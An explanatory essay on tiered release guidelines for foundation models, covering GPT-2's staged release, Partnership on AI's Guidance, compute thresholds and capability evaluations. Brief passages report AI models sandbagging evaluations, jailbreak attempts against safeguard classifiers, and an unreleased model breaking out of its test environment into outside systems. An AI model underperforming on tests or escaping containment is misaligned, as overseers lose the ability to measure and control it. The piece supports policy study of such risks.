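# Tiered release guidelines for foundation models: what they ask, how experts draft them, and what they leave open

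## What release guidance is and where it came from

Release guidelines for foundation models are lists of safety practices for organisations that build large AI models and make them available to others. Tiered guidelines recommend more practices for more capable models and for releases that give the provider more to oversee. The fullest example is *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (the Guidance), a voluntary document first published in October 2023 by Partnership on AI, a non-profit body of companies, universities, media organisations and civil society groups.

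### Models, providers and weights

A foundation model is trained on broad data, and others can adapt it to many uses. The Center for Research on Foundation Models at Stanford University introduced the term in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021). It chose the word "foundation" to stress that such a model is central but incomplete. Somebody still has to turn the model into a product, and every product built on it inherits its defects.

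The provider is the organisation that trains the model and makes it available. A downstream developer builds a product on a model that someone else trained, such as a homework tutor that runs on a general chatbot model. Some companies train models and also build products on them, as OpenAI does with the GPT models and ChatGPT.

A model's weights are the very large set of numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. They hold what the model has learned, which is why *Beyond the Binary* (2026) treats them as central to the debate on openness. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model, retrain it on new material or remove its safety features. A provider cannot recall weights after publishing them, and Partnership on AI notes that the original developer will in effect be unable to shut down the systems that others build with them.

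The alternative is a hosted interface. The weights stay on the provider's servers, and users send requests and receive outputs through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software query the model. The provider can then log requests, limit their number and cut off users who break the rules.

Releasing a model is a separate decision from building it. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) describes a supply chain in which data, hardware, energy, labour and code go into the model, a distribution channel such as an API makes it available to others, and applications come last. Building the model takes immense resources, while using it often takes far fewer. Once the model is built, the provider can still choose any form of release or keep the model's existence secret.

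### GPT-2, 2019

OpenAI made that choice a public controversy on 14 February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (roughly, its weights) trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it would release a much smaller version and a technical paper, but withhold the full model's weights, the training code and the dataset. It feared that people would use the full model to produce "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale", such as misleading news articles, impersonations and phishing messages.

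OpenAI wrote that it was not sure the decision was right. It conceded that some researchers could reproduce the work, and hoped only to keep their number small at first and give the field time to discuss what such models might do.

In February OpenAI promised only a further public discussion in six months, and it did not adopt the term "staged release" until May. It used the term to mean the gradual release of a family of models, with time between the steps to study each one. The smallest version had 124 million parameters by OpenAI's later count. A version with 355 million followed in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November, nine months after the announcement. Selected partners in AI and security research received the larger versions earlier. In August OpenAI wrote that a partner's findings, or misuse of the version just released, could still change its plan for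 the last step.

OpenAI reported in November that its partners at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.07 for the 355-million one. OpenAI took the small gap between the top two as a reason to release, though a series of small steps can add up to a large one. Partners at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could fine-tune the model (train it further on their own material) to write propaganda. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which the company judged too low for the detector to be used alone.

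OpenAI also reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". But the public had only the smaller versions until November, so nine months without such evidence could equally mean that the caution worked or that there had been little to be cautious about.

Reactions to the decision split by profession. According to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, many machine learning researchers saw it as a deliberate attempt to create hype, and many thought it damaged academic openness and made the results harder to check. People in AI policy were mostly pleased that someone had begun to work out norms, even if this model was not especially risky.

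The most developed criticism came from Hugh Zhang (2019), in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*. Zhang distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, which societies have to restrict, from deceptive ones, such as photo editing, which lose most of their power once everybody knows about them. He offered Photoshop as proof, since it is everywhere and the public has learned to doubt photographs. He placed GPT-2 in the deceptive category, and argued that its samples were too incoherent for direct misuse and that withholding it would slow research and make claims harder to verify. The analogy seems to me to cover persuasion better than volume, since people still receive spam even when they know machines write it.

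Zhang did allow for a short delay before the release of a risky model, provided that OpenAI committed to a date. OpenAI later did something similar, but without committing to a date.

The Gradient, an online magazine on AI research, also published the opposite case, *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*. Zhang had doubted that GPT-2 was clearly better than publicly available models. In response, the article cited a test of predicting words from long passages. Lower scores are better on this test, and humans score about 1 to 2. GPT-2 scored 8.6, compared with a previous best of 99.

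Meanwhile, other people were rebuilding the model, and CSET counts several researchers who succeeded in whole or in part. One of them, Connor Leahy, announced that he would publish his copy in defiance of OpenAI but dropped the plan after talking to the company and to other researchers. A delay by one provider gains time only while everyone else who could release something similar also holds back, and in 2019 that depended on private conversations. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), a post on the site of the teaching group fast.ai, argued that judging misuse requires people from several disciplines who know the history of neighbouring fields.

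Both points are reasons for organisations to write norms together. In November 2019 OpenAI said it was continuing its work on the question through a Partnership on AI project on publication norms. The project published its recommendations in 2021. Meta cited them the next year when it released its language model OPT-175B, according to Partnership on AI's *Progress Through Partnership*.

### Six levels of release

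By then providers were using many arrangements besides publishing a system or withholding it. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Irene Solaiman (2023) looked at systems announced between 2018 and 2022 and arranged the release options in six levels.

| Level | What people outside the provider get | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | No access, and perhaps no knowledge that the system exists | Google's Imagen, DeepMind's Gopher |
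| Gradual or staged | More over time, with research between the steps | GPT-2 |
| Hosted | Simple queries through a website or chat window | Midjourney |
| Cloud-based or API | Queries from other software, sometimes fine-tuning | GPT-3 at its launch |
| Downloadable | The weights, while other parts such as training data may stay private | OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Every component, with documentation | GPT-J, BLOOM |

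Each step down the table lets outside researchers examine more but gives the provider less control. Solaiman treats this as a conflict because closed release leaves power with a few rich companies, while open release makes misuse hard to trace or stop. She also found that language models with fewer than six billion parameters had mostly been released near the open end, while more powerful models, especially those from large companies, tended to stay closed. Risk and commercial interest may each explain some of that pattern, and her data cannot separate their effects.

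Staged release fits the scale awkwardly because it describes how access changes over time, while the other levels each describe a fixed degree of access. Solaiman classed each system by its first release, though GPT-2 would now count as downloadable. A leak can also cut a staged release short. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted interface, and the weights leaked 12 days later.

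Solaiman later found her scale too narrow. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes release, which determines what is available, from access, which depends on whether people can use it. Anyone could download Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, but running it took at least eight specialised processors, which cost about $200,000, not counting the servers. A closed model with a good chat interface may reach far more people, including malicious ones with few technical skills.

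Solaiman's gradient remains a common starting point. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) starts from it but criticizes it for covering only a developer's decisions about its own interface, and proposes that regulators run the tiers. The gradient also doesn't specify which models belong at each level or what a provider should do there. Solaiman observed in 2023 that no standards body existed to decide what counted as a responsible release.

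### The Guidance

Partnership on AI offered an answer later that year. Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft had launched the organisation in September 2016 (Parloff, 2016, *AI Partnership Launched by Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, and Microsoft*). It now has more than 150 partners. Those listed in its *Annual Report 2025* include OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft, the American Civil Liberties Union and the BBC.

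Companies that the Guidance addresses thus help fund the body that wrote it. Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance* describes the protections against undue influence: corporate money comes mainly as general support not tied to a project, companies and non-profits hold equal numbers of board seats, and the board does not decide the content of projects. These rules limit a funder's direct control, but they do less to limit the softer influence of companies that also take part in the drafting, as several did here through a working group.

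Partnership on AI (2023) released the Guidance in London on 24 October 2023, a week before the British government's AI Safety Summit, and invited public comment until the following January. The core is a grid. One side has three capability tiers (specialised, advanced and frontier), which sort models by what they can do and how much harm they could cause. The other has four release types:

- open, where the provider publishes at least the weights;
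- restricted, where users reach the model only through an interface that the provider controls;
- closed, where only staff and a few outside testers have access;
- research, where the provider shares a limited model to demonstrate an idea.

Unlike Solaiman's scale, the grid treats hosted and API access as one type and all published weights as another. It also drops staged release as a type. A provider planning a phased rollout picks its current stage and returns to the Guidance when it reaches the next one.

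Three tiers and four types make twelve combinations. The provider selects one on Partnership on AI's website and receives the practices for it, grouped under as many as 22 guidelines, such as internal safety evaluation or monitoring after release. All 22 apply to frontier models under restricted release. For the frontier tier, Partnership on AI also recommends staged release and restricted access until the provider has demonstrated adequate safeguards. Staged release, which OpenAI called an experiment in 2019, has thus become standard advice for the most capable models.

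Each guideline has two grades of practice. Baseline practices are the suggested minimum for meeting the Guidance, and recommended practices go beyond it. A practice's grade can change with the type of model and the type of release. For example, monitoring a model after release is a baseline practice for a frontier model in a research release, but only a recommended practice for a specialised model with open weights.

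Partnership on AI presents the whole Guidance as voluntary, including the baseline practices, so a provider that ignores one of them falls short of the Guidance but breaks no rule. Partnership on AI does not intend the document to replace regulation and warns that it is not a full set of instructions for implementation.

### Guidance, company frameworks and law

Three kinds of document differ in who writes them and in what happens when a provider does not comply. News coverage and policy debate often confuse them, partly because the same practices appear in all three.

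Shared guidance, such as the Partnership on AI document, comes from a group of organisations and is meant for every provider, including those that didn't help draft it. Following it is voluntary, and its influence depends on reputation and on how widely others adopt it.

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which safeguards it must have in place when it measures certain dangerous capabilities in its models. One example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which covers only Anthropic's models and which Anthropic can revise. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025.

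Binding law applies whether or not a provider agrees with it. The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models, the Act's near-equivalent of foundation models, and allows for fines. Bengio and colleagues found that most risk management is still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to make some practices legal requirements.

Voluntary guidance and law are not entirely separate. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but a provider that signs and follows it can use it to show that it meets its duties under the AI Act. Partnership on AI contributed to drafting the code, so practices that began as advice have at least one route towards the law.

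## Placing a model by capability and release type

A provider using the Guidance has to choose a capability tier and a release type, and decide whether its release is a significant update of an existing model. Providers classify their own models, so the result depends on how well the questions distinguish one model from another.

### The questions for each tier

Partnership on AI gives a description, a few questions and examples for each tier. Answering "yes" to any one of the questions is enough to put a model in that tier.

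A model counts as specialised if it serves a narrow, well-defined task, is less useful in other contexts, or presents a lower risk of misuse. The only example given is music generation. Models in this tier have tight limits on their input, the subjects they cover and the complexity of their output.

The advanced tier covers general-purpose models, such as chatbots, and narrow models that people could use dangerously. A model qualifies if it works across many contexts or handles several media. It also qualifies if it generates text, audio or video that people have trouble telling from the real thing, or if it could help someone impersonate others, spread disinformation, or carry out a cyber, chemical or biological attack. The examples include image generators, code generators and GPT-4.

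For the frontier tier, the provider answers four questions:

- Are the model's capabilities significantly more advanced than the current state of the art?
- Does the model use parameters or computing resources that greatly exceed current standards?
- Does it show evidence of self-learning beyond what current AI can do?
- Does the provider let it execute commands or act directly in the real world, through released interfaces or applications?

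The only example here is "extremely large multimodal models", without the name of any product.

Since a single "yes" is enough, many models qualify for two tiers at once. The provider should then choose the higher one, because some unnecessary work is better than the risk of skipping a test that would have found a serious problem. A provider also can't stop after the specialised questions, because a "yes" further up overrides them.

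### Three worked examples

The table applies the most informative questions to a music generator, a voice-cloning model and Claude Opus 5.5, a general-purpose model that Anthropic sells in 2026.

| Question (and its tier) | Music generator | Voice cloner | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, well-defined task? (specialised) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Output hard to tell from reality? (advanced) | Depends on the generator | Yes | Yes |
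| Useful for impersonation, disinformation or attacks? (advanced) | Only if it imitates singers | Yes | Yes |
| Well beyond the state of the art? (frontier) | No | No | No |
| Acts in the real world through the provider's interfaces? (frontier) | No | No | Yes |
| Resulting tier | Specialised or advanced | Advanced | Frontier |

The music generator is harder to place than Partnership on AI's example suggests. A program that produces simple instrumental loops is specialised. One that produces songs listeners take for recordings of a human singer generates realistic synthetic audio, a criterion Partnership on AI applies to narrow models too. Under the higher-tier rule, that program is advanced, even though the website lists music generation as specialised.

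The questions work best on the voice cloner. It is good at impersonation, though its provider might call it specialised because it does one narrow thing. Partnership on AI lists voice impersonation among its advanced examples and says it avoids treating size or generality as the only signs of risk.

Opus 5.5 qualifies for the frontier tier only because it can take actions. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, a product page with a table of test results, Opus 5.5 scored 87.2% on part of OSWorld 2.1, a test of how well a model operates a computer. It trails Anthropic's Fable 5.2 on nearly every test in the same table, so it is hardly a significant advance on the state of the art.

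### Release type, stage and updates

The open, restricted and closed release types depend on who can access the model, while the research type depends on the release's purpose and the model's quality. The research type covers releases that showcase research, models that would need significant extra work before commercial use, and models that perform worse than their commercial equivalents.

A release of the weights of a rough experimental model qualifies as both open and research. Partnership on AI's rule about choosing the higher category applies only to tiers, and it has no such rule for release types. It describes research releases as restricted, which suggests that a freely downloadable experimental model belongs under open, but it leaves providers to infer this.

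Under the rule on phased rollouts, a provider uses several lists in turn. For example, it might use the closed list while staff test the model in January, the restricted list when customers get access through an API in June, and the open list when it publishes the weights a year later. But some practices have to start long before the stage they belong to. In 2024 Partnership on AI issued a checklist for frontier models under restricted release, as part of the expanded version of its *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023). The checklist's baseline practices include forecasting the model's capabilities before development and writing a plan for testing and risk management before research begins. A provider that first reads the checklist when its API is ready is too late to do either, so it makes sense to read the list for the planned stage early.

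The last choice is how to classify an update. An update is significant if it drastically enhances the model's architecture, knowledge, media or capabilities beyond the initial release, poses novel risks that need additional evaluation, or meaningfully expands what people could do with the model, for good or ill. Again, meeting one criterion is enough. Examples from Partnership on AI are adding video to a text-only model and connecting a model to live databases. For significant updates, Partnership on AI encourages the provider to revisit the guidelines and renew its governance processes as needed.

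Comparing each update with the initial release is sensible, because comparing it with the previous update could let a long series of small improvements pass without review. But Partnership on AI doesn't quantify "drastically", and a provider may have to evaluate an update to find out whether it needs evaluation.

Version numbers are a poor guide to capability. In August 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise, a hacking contest with planted security flaws. Three months later, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76%, as Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported. Judged by version number alone, the change from 5 to 5.1 would have looked like a minor update.

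Providers can also change what users get by loosening a model's safeguards, without improving the model itself. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests in early testing than Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says the new safeguards are just as robust, so the difference may be mostly harmless requests that the old ones blocked by mistake. Partnership on AI's examples of significant updates are all additions to the model, so a provider could easily overlook a change to its safeguards.

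### The moving frontier

Three of the four frontier questions compare a model with other models of its day, so the answers can change even if the model doesn't. For example, a chatbot that has no tools but is well ahead of its rivals is a frontier model at launch. If its rivals have overtaken it two years later, the answer to all three comparative questions is "no", and the same weights belong in the advanced tier.

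This matters little while a model simply stays in service, because the selection steps don't include placing an unchanged model again. It matters when the provider moves to a new stage of release. Partnership on AI advises against releasing frontier models openly until the provider has demonstrated adequate safeguards. A provider that waits long enough before publishing the weights can select "advanced" instead of "frontier" and avoid that advice without having demonstrated those safeguards.

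The wording was strange even at launch. In 2023, Partnership on AI listed GPT-4 as advanced, when it was among the strongest models available, and described the Guidance as covering models "from existing to frontier". Read literally, "frontier" then meant models that did not exist yet. The website also doesn't specify whether the state of the art includes models that companies have built but not released.

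Other bodies have the same difficulty defining "frontier." According to *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, counts a general-purpose model as frontier if it outperforms all models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months. This definition is also relative, but a model keeps its status until a better one has been widely deployed for a year, so several competing models can be frontier models at the same time.

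There is a good argument for moving the line that determines which models get the most careful testing. The newest models deserve the most scrutiny because nobody yet knows how they fail or how people will misuse them. After two years on the market, a model's faults are better known, and its marginal risk (the risk it adds beyond that of tools people already have) has probably fallen. A fixed line would also eventually cover almost every new model, and the most careful testing would become routine paperwork. Partnership on AI expects its definitions to evolve and promises to keep updating its categories.

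This answers part of the objection. Novelty wears off, but a model that could help someone attack a hospital's computers in 2024 can still do so in 2026, and the hospital may not have improved its defences. The advanced tier reduces this problem because its question about attacks doesn't involve comparison with other models. An ageing model that could assist an attack therefore stays in at least that tier, and loses only the practices that apply to frontier models but not to advanced ones.

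The question about acting in the real world has the opposite problem. It involves no comparison, so models that meet it continue to do so, and more meet it every year. Anthropic's table gives computer-use scores between 79.5% and 89.3% for five current models from three companies. These are leading models, so their scores are weak evidence about cheaper ones. But Partnership on AI itself noted in 2024 that companies were increasingly building foundation models into operating systems and services as agents. Its website lists ChatGPT among the advanced examples, but OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent in July 2025, and a chatbot that takes actions for its users is a frontier model by this question alone.

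If most general-purpose models belong to the frontier tier, the advanced tier contains mainly image generators, voice cloners and chatbots without tools. Providers of fairly ordinary assistants would then face the longest list of practices, and some would probably decide the Guidance is not meant for them.

The 2024 checklist says that a model could be frontier if it meets "at least some of these criteria", which a provider might take to mean more than one. The website still says that meeting any one is enough.

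Another difficulty is that acting in the real world depends partly on how a model is released, since the test is whether the provider enables it. A company could move its model to a lower tier by switching off its tools, even if a customer connected the same model to a browser the next day. It might be cleaner to assess tools separately from capability, as Partnership on AI already does with release type.

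### Drawing the line by training compute

Lawmakers have mostly preferred to use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform while a model learns. Companies can estimate it before training starts, and Rijo describes it as easy to count and hard to fake.

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk" and does not use the word "frontier". Models with systemic risk have "high-impact capabilities", as defined in Article 3(64). Under Article 51(2), a model is presumed to have these capabilities once its training exceeds 10^25 operations. European Commission guidelines of July 2025 require the provider to notify the authorities within two weeks of crossing that threshold.

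California and New York set the compute threshold ten times higher. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, applies to foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million count as large frontier developers and have further duties. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026, uses the same compute and revenue thresholds.

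The factor of ten changes how many models are covered. Rijo cites the research group Epoch AI, which by June 2025 had counted 33 publicly disclosed models from 12 developers at or above 10^25 operations. Far fewer were above 10^26. GPT-4, the earliest of the 33, is above the European threshold, though Partnership on AI put it in its middle tier.

A fixed compute threshold prevents a model from changing tier when the model itself hasn't changed. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations, such as GPT-4, stays above the threshold long after other models have surpassed it. But more models cross the threshold as computing gets cheaper. The EU combines a fixed threshold with a definition that shifts as models improve. Article 3(64) describes high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models.

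The larger weakness is that training compute is only loosely connected with danger. A voice cloner can be an excellent tool for fraud with a small fraction of the training a chatbot needs. Developers also learn to get the same performance from less compute, and they can use distillation, which means training a new model on a stronger model's outputs. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it warned that distillation could spread near-frontier abilities to models without suitable safeguards. A distilled model might need far less compute than the original and could stay below every legal threshold.

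Compute also doesn't measure how widely a model is released, so the same figure can apply to a model that only five engineers can use and to one that anybody can download. The revenue test in the American laws has a gap too, because a developer's revenue has no bearing on what its model can do. A small company with a very large model avoids the further duties, though lawmakers may well accept this to spare small companies.

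### Drawing the line by measured danger

The other option is to test a model for specific dangerous abilities and tie the safeguards to the results. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) does this for three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. In a post on the new version, OpenAI defined a High model as one that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and a Critical model as one that could introduce unprecedented new pathways.

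Each level brings obligations. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside analysis, explains that a High rating in biology, cybersecurity or self-improvement requires security controls. In biology and cybersecurity, it also requires safeguards against misuse if OpenAI releases the model externally. The analysis notes that OpenAI had not yet said how it would respond to a Critical rating and gave no details of the tests.

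This gap became important in 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) then reported that OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework. On 1 September, after further evaluations, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) placed Astra at Critical, making it the first OpenAI model at that level. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

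Even the developer, with full access to the model, needed more than three weeks to classify it. OpenAI handles such doubt much as Partnership on AI does. Axios reported in December 2025 that the company was already planning as though each new model could reach High in cybersecurity.

Measuring danger directly avoids the main faults of the other two methods. An old model is not treated as harmless just because newer ones overtake it, and a small model with a dangerous skill can cross the threshold. But testers find only the dangers they look for. OpenAI handles persuasion outside the framework, through its rules on model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. A voice cloner that could imitate any politician would therefore score nothing in the three tracked areas, but it could be classified immediately using Partnership on AI's questions on impersonation and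 disinformation.

The thresholds also leave much to judgement. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, complained that Anthropic gathers a lot of data on each new model and then decides by feel whether it has crossed a threshold. In one biology exercise, no team using the model produced a report that scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. He agreed that the model had not reached Anthropic's second biology threshold, but wanted to know what score would have been high enough. His complaint is fair, and companies could partly address it by naming that score before running the test. He also thinks Anthropic usually decides well, though he disputed its conclusion about how much the model speeds up AI research.

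The measurements have two further problems. First, a model may do worse on a test than it could, and OpenAI lists "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance, among the subjects it is still studying. Second, results from different companies often can't be compared. In Anthropic's table, for example, each company's score on one cybersecurity test comes from a different set of tasks. One company's "High" capability rating may not match another's, whereas 10^26 operations is the same quantity for every company.

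Partnership on AI's questions are vaguer than either alternative, but a small provider can answer them in an afternoon without a testing laboratory. A provider with more resources could use test results to answer the question about cyber, chemical and biological attacks.

### What four release types leave out

The release types also have gaps, mostly within restricted release, which covers both a chatbot open to anyone with an email address and a model that only a few approved organisations may use.

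The second arrangement is vetted access, in which the provider checks users' identity or purpose before giving them access. It has become an important way to release the most capable models. In June 2026, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the US government's request, TechCentral reported. OpenAI described the limit as a short-term step before a wider launch. Anthropic now runs two verification programmes, one for security teams and one for life scientists.

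Partnership on AI's 2024 checklist treats vetting as a practice, not as part of the release type. Identity or eligibility checks are a baseline practice for frontier models under restricted release. The rule on phased rollouts therefore does little for a provider like OpenAI. When GPT-5.6 goes from a few partners to the general public, far more people could misuse it, but the release type is still "restricted" and the list of practices stays the same.

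Developers can also vet people before letting them download a model. *How Does Access Impact Risk?* (Brammer, 2023), a study for the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, calls this gated downloadable access. Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers this way in February 2023, and the weights leaked within about a week of the first applications. Partnership on AI's restricted type excludes direct possession of the model, and its open type assumes a public release, so a gated download fits neither.

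The four release types do not distinguish providers that offer fine-tuning through an interface from those that offer none, though the difference may matter. A customer uploads training examples, the provider adjusts a copy of the model on its own servers, and the customer then uses that copy. The release is restricted because the weights never leave the provider, but the customer has still changed how the model behaves, which is one of the main reasons people want open weights. Brammer cites researchers who removed the safety training from an open version of Llama 2 for less than $200. A provider that hosts the fine-tuning can screen the examples and test the result, so the risk should be lower than with downloadable weights, but it is still higher than with a provider that offers no fine-tuning.

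Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are hard to place because they are the same underlying model with two levels of safeguards. Fable 5 is available to everyone. Separate AI systems called classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation, and redirect them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic says this happens in fewer than 5% of sessions. Mythos 5 has the cyber safeguards lifted, and at launch only a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies could use it. Anthropic also planned a variant for biologists, with the biology and chemistry safeguards removed and the cyber ones in place.

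Apart from a suspension in June 2026, Anthropic has kept to this design. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, from November 2026, again share one model, though biology requests now go to Opus 5. Help Net Security reports that business customers outside the cyber programme can also use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws.

The Guidance classes all of these versions as frontier and restricted, so it assigns them the same practices. That seems wrong for cybersecurity, where the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on Anthropic's test tasks, while Mythos 5 is one of the strongest systems available. A provider could argue that Fable belongs in a lower tier because its users cannot access the dangerous abilities.

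A strong reason to resist that argument is that the model still has the abilities, and its safeguards may fail. Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak (a method that reliably defeats the safeguards) and found none, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks completely. It is therefore safer to place the model by what it can do without safeguards. The difference between Fable and Mythos would then belong under release type, though no existing type covers it.

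The closed development category is also too broad. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into three stages: research in sealed test environments, internal deployment for employees' practical work, and external deployment. A model needs a safety review to advance to the next stage. Partnership on AI's closed type covers the first two stages, although a model deployed internally can access far more than one in a sealed environment.

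### How risk changes with access

Brammer's study examined how much such differences matter. Over six months in 2023, the institute surveyed and interviewed people from AI companies, think tanks, governments and universities, and held closed meetings of a working group. Starting from Solaiman's gradient, the group defined seven levels of access. It then rated six kinds of risk at each level on a five-step scale and revised the ratings through many rounds of debate.

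A race to the bottom is the risk that companies cut corners on safety to keep up with one another. Hidden capabilities are abilities that the developer did not foresee. Compliance failure means nobody can enforce the rules for using the model. Loss of human oversight covers models that act, or copy themselves, without a person checking. The other two risks are malicious use and the reinforcement of social bias.

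| Level of access | Race to the bottom | Malicious use | Hidden capabilities | Compliance failure | Loss of human oversight | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Fully closed | Low | Low | Low | Low | Low | Medium-high |
| 1. Published paper | Medium | Low | Low-medium | Low | Low | Low |
| 2. Queries through an API | Low | Low-medium | Low | Low | Low | High |
| 3. API with insight into components | Medium | Medium | Low | Low | Low | Medium-high |
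| 4. Gated download | Medium-high | Medium-high | Medium-high | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| 5. Ungated download | High | Medium-high | Medium-high | Medium-high | Medium-high | Medium |
| 6. Fully open | High | High | High | High | High | Medium |

Five of the six risks are highest for the most open releases. The sixth, bias, is highest for models behind a simple API, because millions of people may use the model while none of them can examine it. Greater openness helps researchers find the bias, but the developer can't make people replace copies they have already downloaded.

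The ratings support Partnership on AI's main division. For hidden capabilities, compliance failure and loss of human oversight, the largest jump comes between level 3 and level 4, the first level at which users can download the model. That is roughly the border between restricted and open release. The differences within restricted release are smaller. Going from level 2 to level 3 raises the rating for malicious use by one step and the rating for the race to the bottom by two. The scheme also has no level for fine-tuning through an interface, because providers at level 3 prevent users from modifying the model.

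Brammer acknowledges that some of the table's ratings rest on the group's collective judgement where data was lacking. The ratings for a race to the bottom assume that one winner will take the whole market. The table also leaves out the benefits of access, which the study discusses separately, so it cannot show which level is best overall.

The ratings don't account for capability, so a weak model and a very strong one get the same rating at the same level of access. For loss of human oversight, this no longer looks right. The group's best estimate was that this risk was low for fully closed models (level 0), because no known study had found a case. In July 2026, during internal cyber testing, an unreleased level 0 model from OpenAI got into outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on sealed environments alone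 to contain highly capable models.

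## What providers are asked to do in each combination

Partnership on AI's website lists the most practices for frontier models under restricted release, the way many companies sell their strongest chatbots and agents. This list contains all 22 guidelines and 63 baseline practices, counting each bullet point once. Most of the other lists are shorter versions of it.

Five of the guidelines cover research and development, six the period before release, four the period after it, and seven the model's effects on society at every stage. The list is broad because Partnership on AI counts bias, overreliance on AI and bad treatment of workers as safety risks, as well as criminal misuse. It also includes "speculative" risks, which nobody has yet observed repeatedly or studied thoroughly.

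### Research and development

Suppose a company wants to train a new general-purpose assistant and sell access to it through an API. Under guideline 1, it scans for novel risks. It runs experiments to find early signs of malicious uses, harm to society and dangerous capabilities such as persuasion. It also studies what could happen if customers build the model into products the company never planned for. The baseline includes regular red teaming, in which people attack a model to find its faults.

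Guideline 2 is responsible iteration, which means working up to the full model in steps. Before development, the company forecasts what the model will be able to do. It then trains a small version, tests it, fixes any problems, updates the forecast and moves on to a larger version. The company tries the full model in a limited, experimental setting before it considers a full launch. This limited trial is similar to staged release.

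Even a wrong forecast is useful, because a company has a reason to slow down if the small version is already better at hacking than it predicted the large one would be. But the method misses abilities that appear only at full size. Partnership on AI's description of responsible iteration as an "emerging and less-explored guardrail" is fair.

Guideline 3 covers security against leaks, theft and tampering. The company adopts cybersecurity standards at the start of development and hires people to try to break in. It also checks for data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in the training data. Bug bounties (rewards for outsiders who report flaws) are a recommended practice.

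Guideline 4 asks the company to write a pre-systems card before research begins. The card describes the development team and the planned training data, tests, safety evaluations and responsible AI practices. The company updates it as plans change. The more familiar system card, which AI companies often publish when they launch a model, describes how they tested the model and what they found.

Writing all this down early lets someone later compare the plan with what the company did. A company writing a report at launch can leave out a test that went badly, but this is harder if the test was in the plan. Medical researchers register their trials in advance for much the same reason.

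Partnership on AI describes the card as a form of disclosure, but the baseline practices ask the company to submit it to regulators only where they require it. Elsewhere, the company could meet the baseline without showing the card to any outsiders. Showing it to independent experts is a recommended practice, as is writing a safety case, a reasoned argument that the model is safe enough to develop.

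Under guideline 5, the company sets up bodies to oversee the project, such as an independent safety board or an ethics review. Their rules should cover when not to release a model, though Partnership on AI suggests no threshold for unacceptable risk.

### Before release

Three of the six guidelines for this period concern testing. For internal evaluation (guideline 6), the company brings together staff from security, ethics, social science and other fields. They test the model for unfairness, harmful outputs and new risks in its intended uses and other foreseeable uses.

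Under guideline 7, on external evaluation, the company gives outside researchers enough access, computing power and time to look properly for problems its staff missed. It also has independent parties audit the model and guards against the model leaking through the evaluators. Partnership on AI concedes that robust third-party auditing "remains an open challenge", so there may be little prevailing best practice in auditing for a company to follow.

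Red teaming appears in guideline 1 and also has its own guideline (8). It should continue throughout development, and the red team should include outside experts and people whom the model might affect. The company should choose outside testers who are independent and have a reason to look for flaws. After each kind of test, the company should address the risks and change its release plans if necessary.

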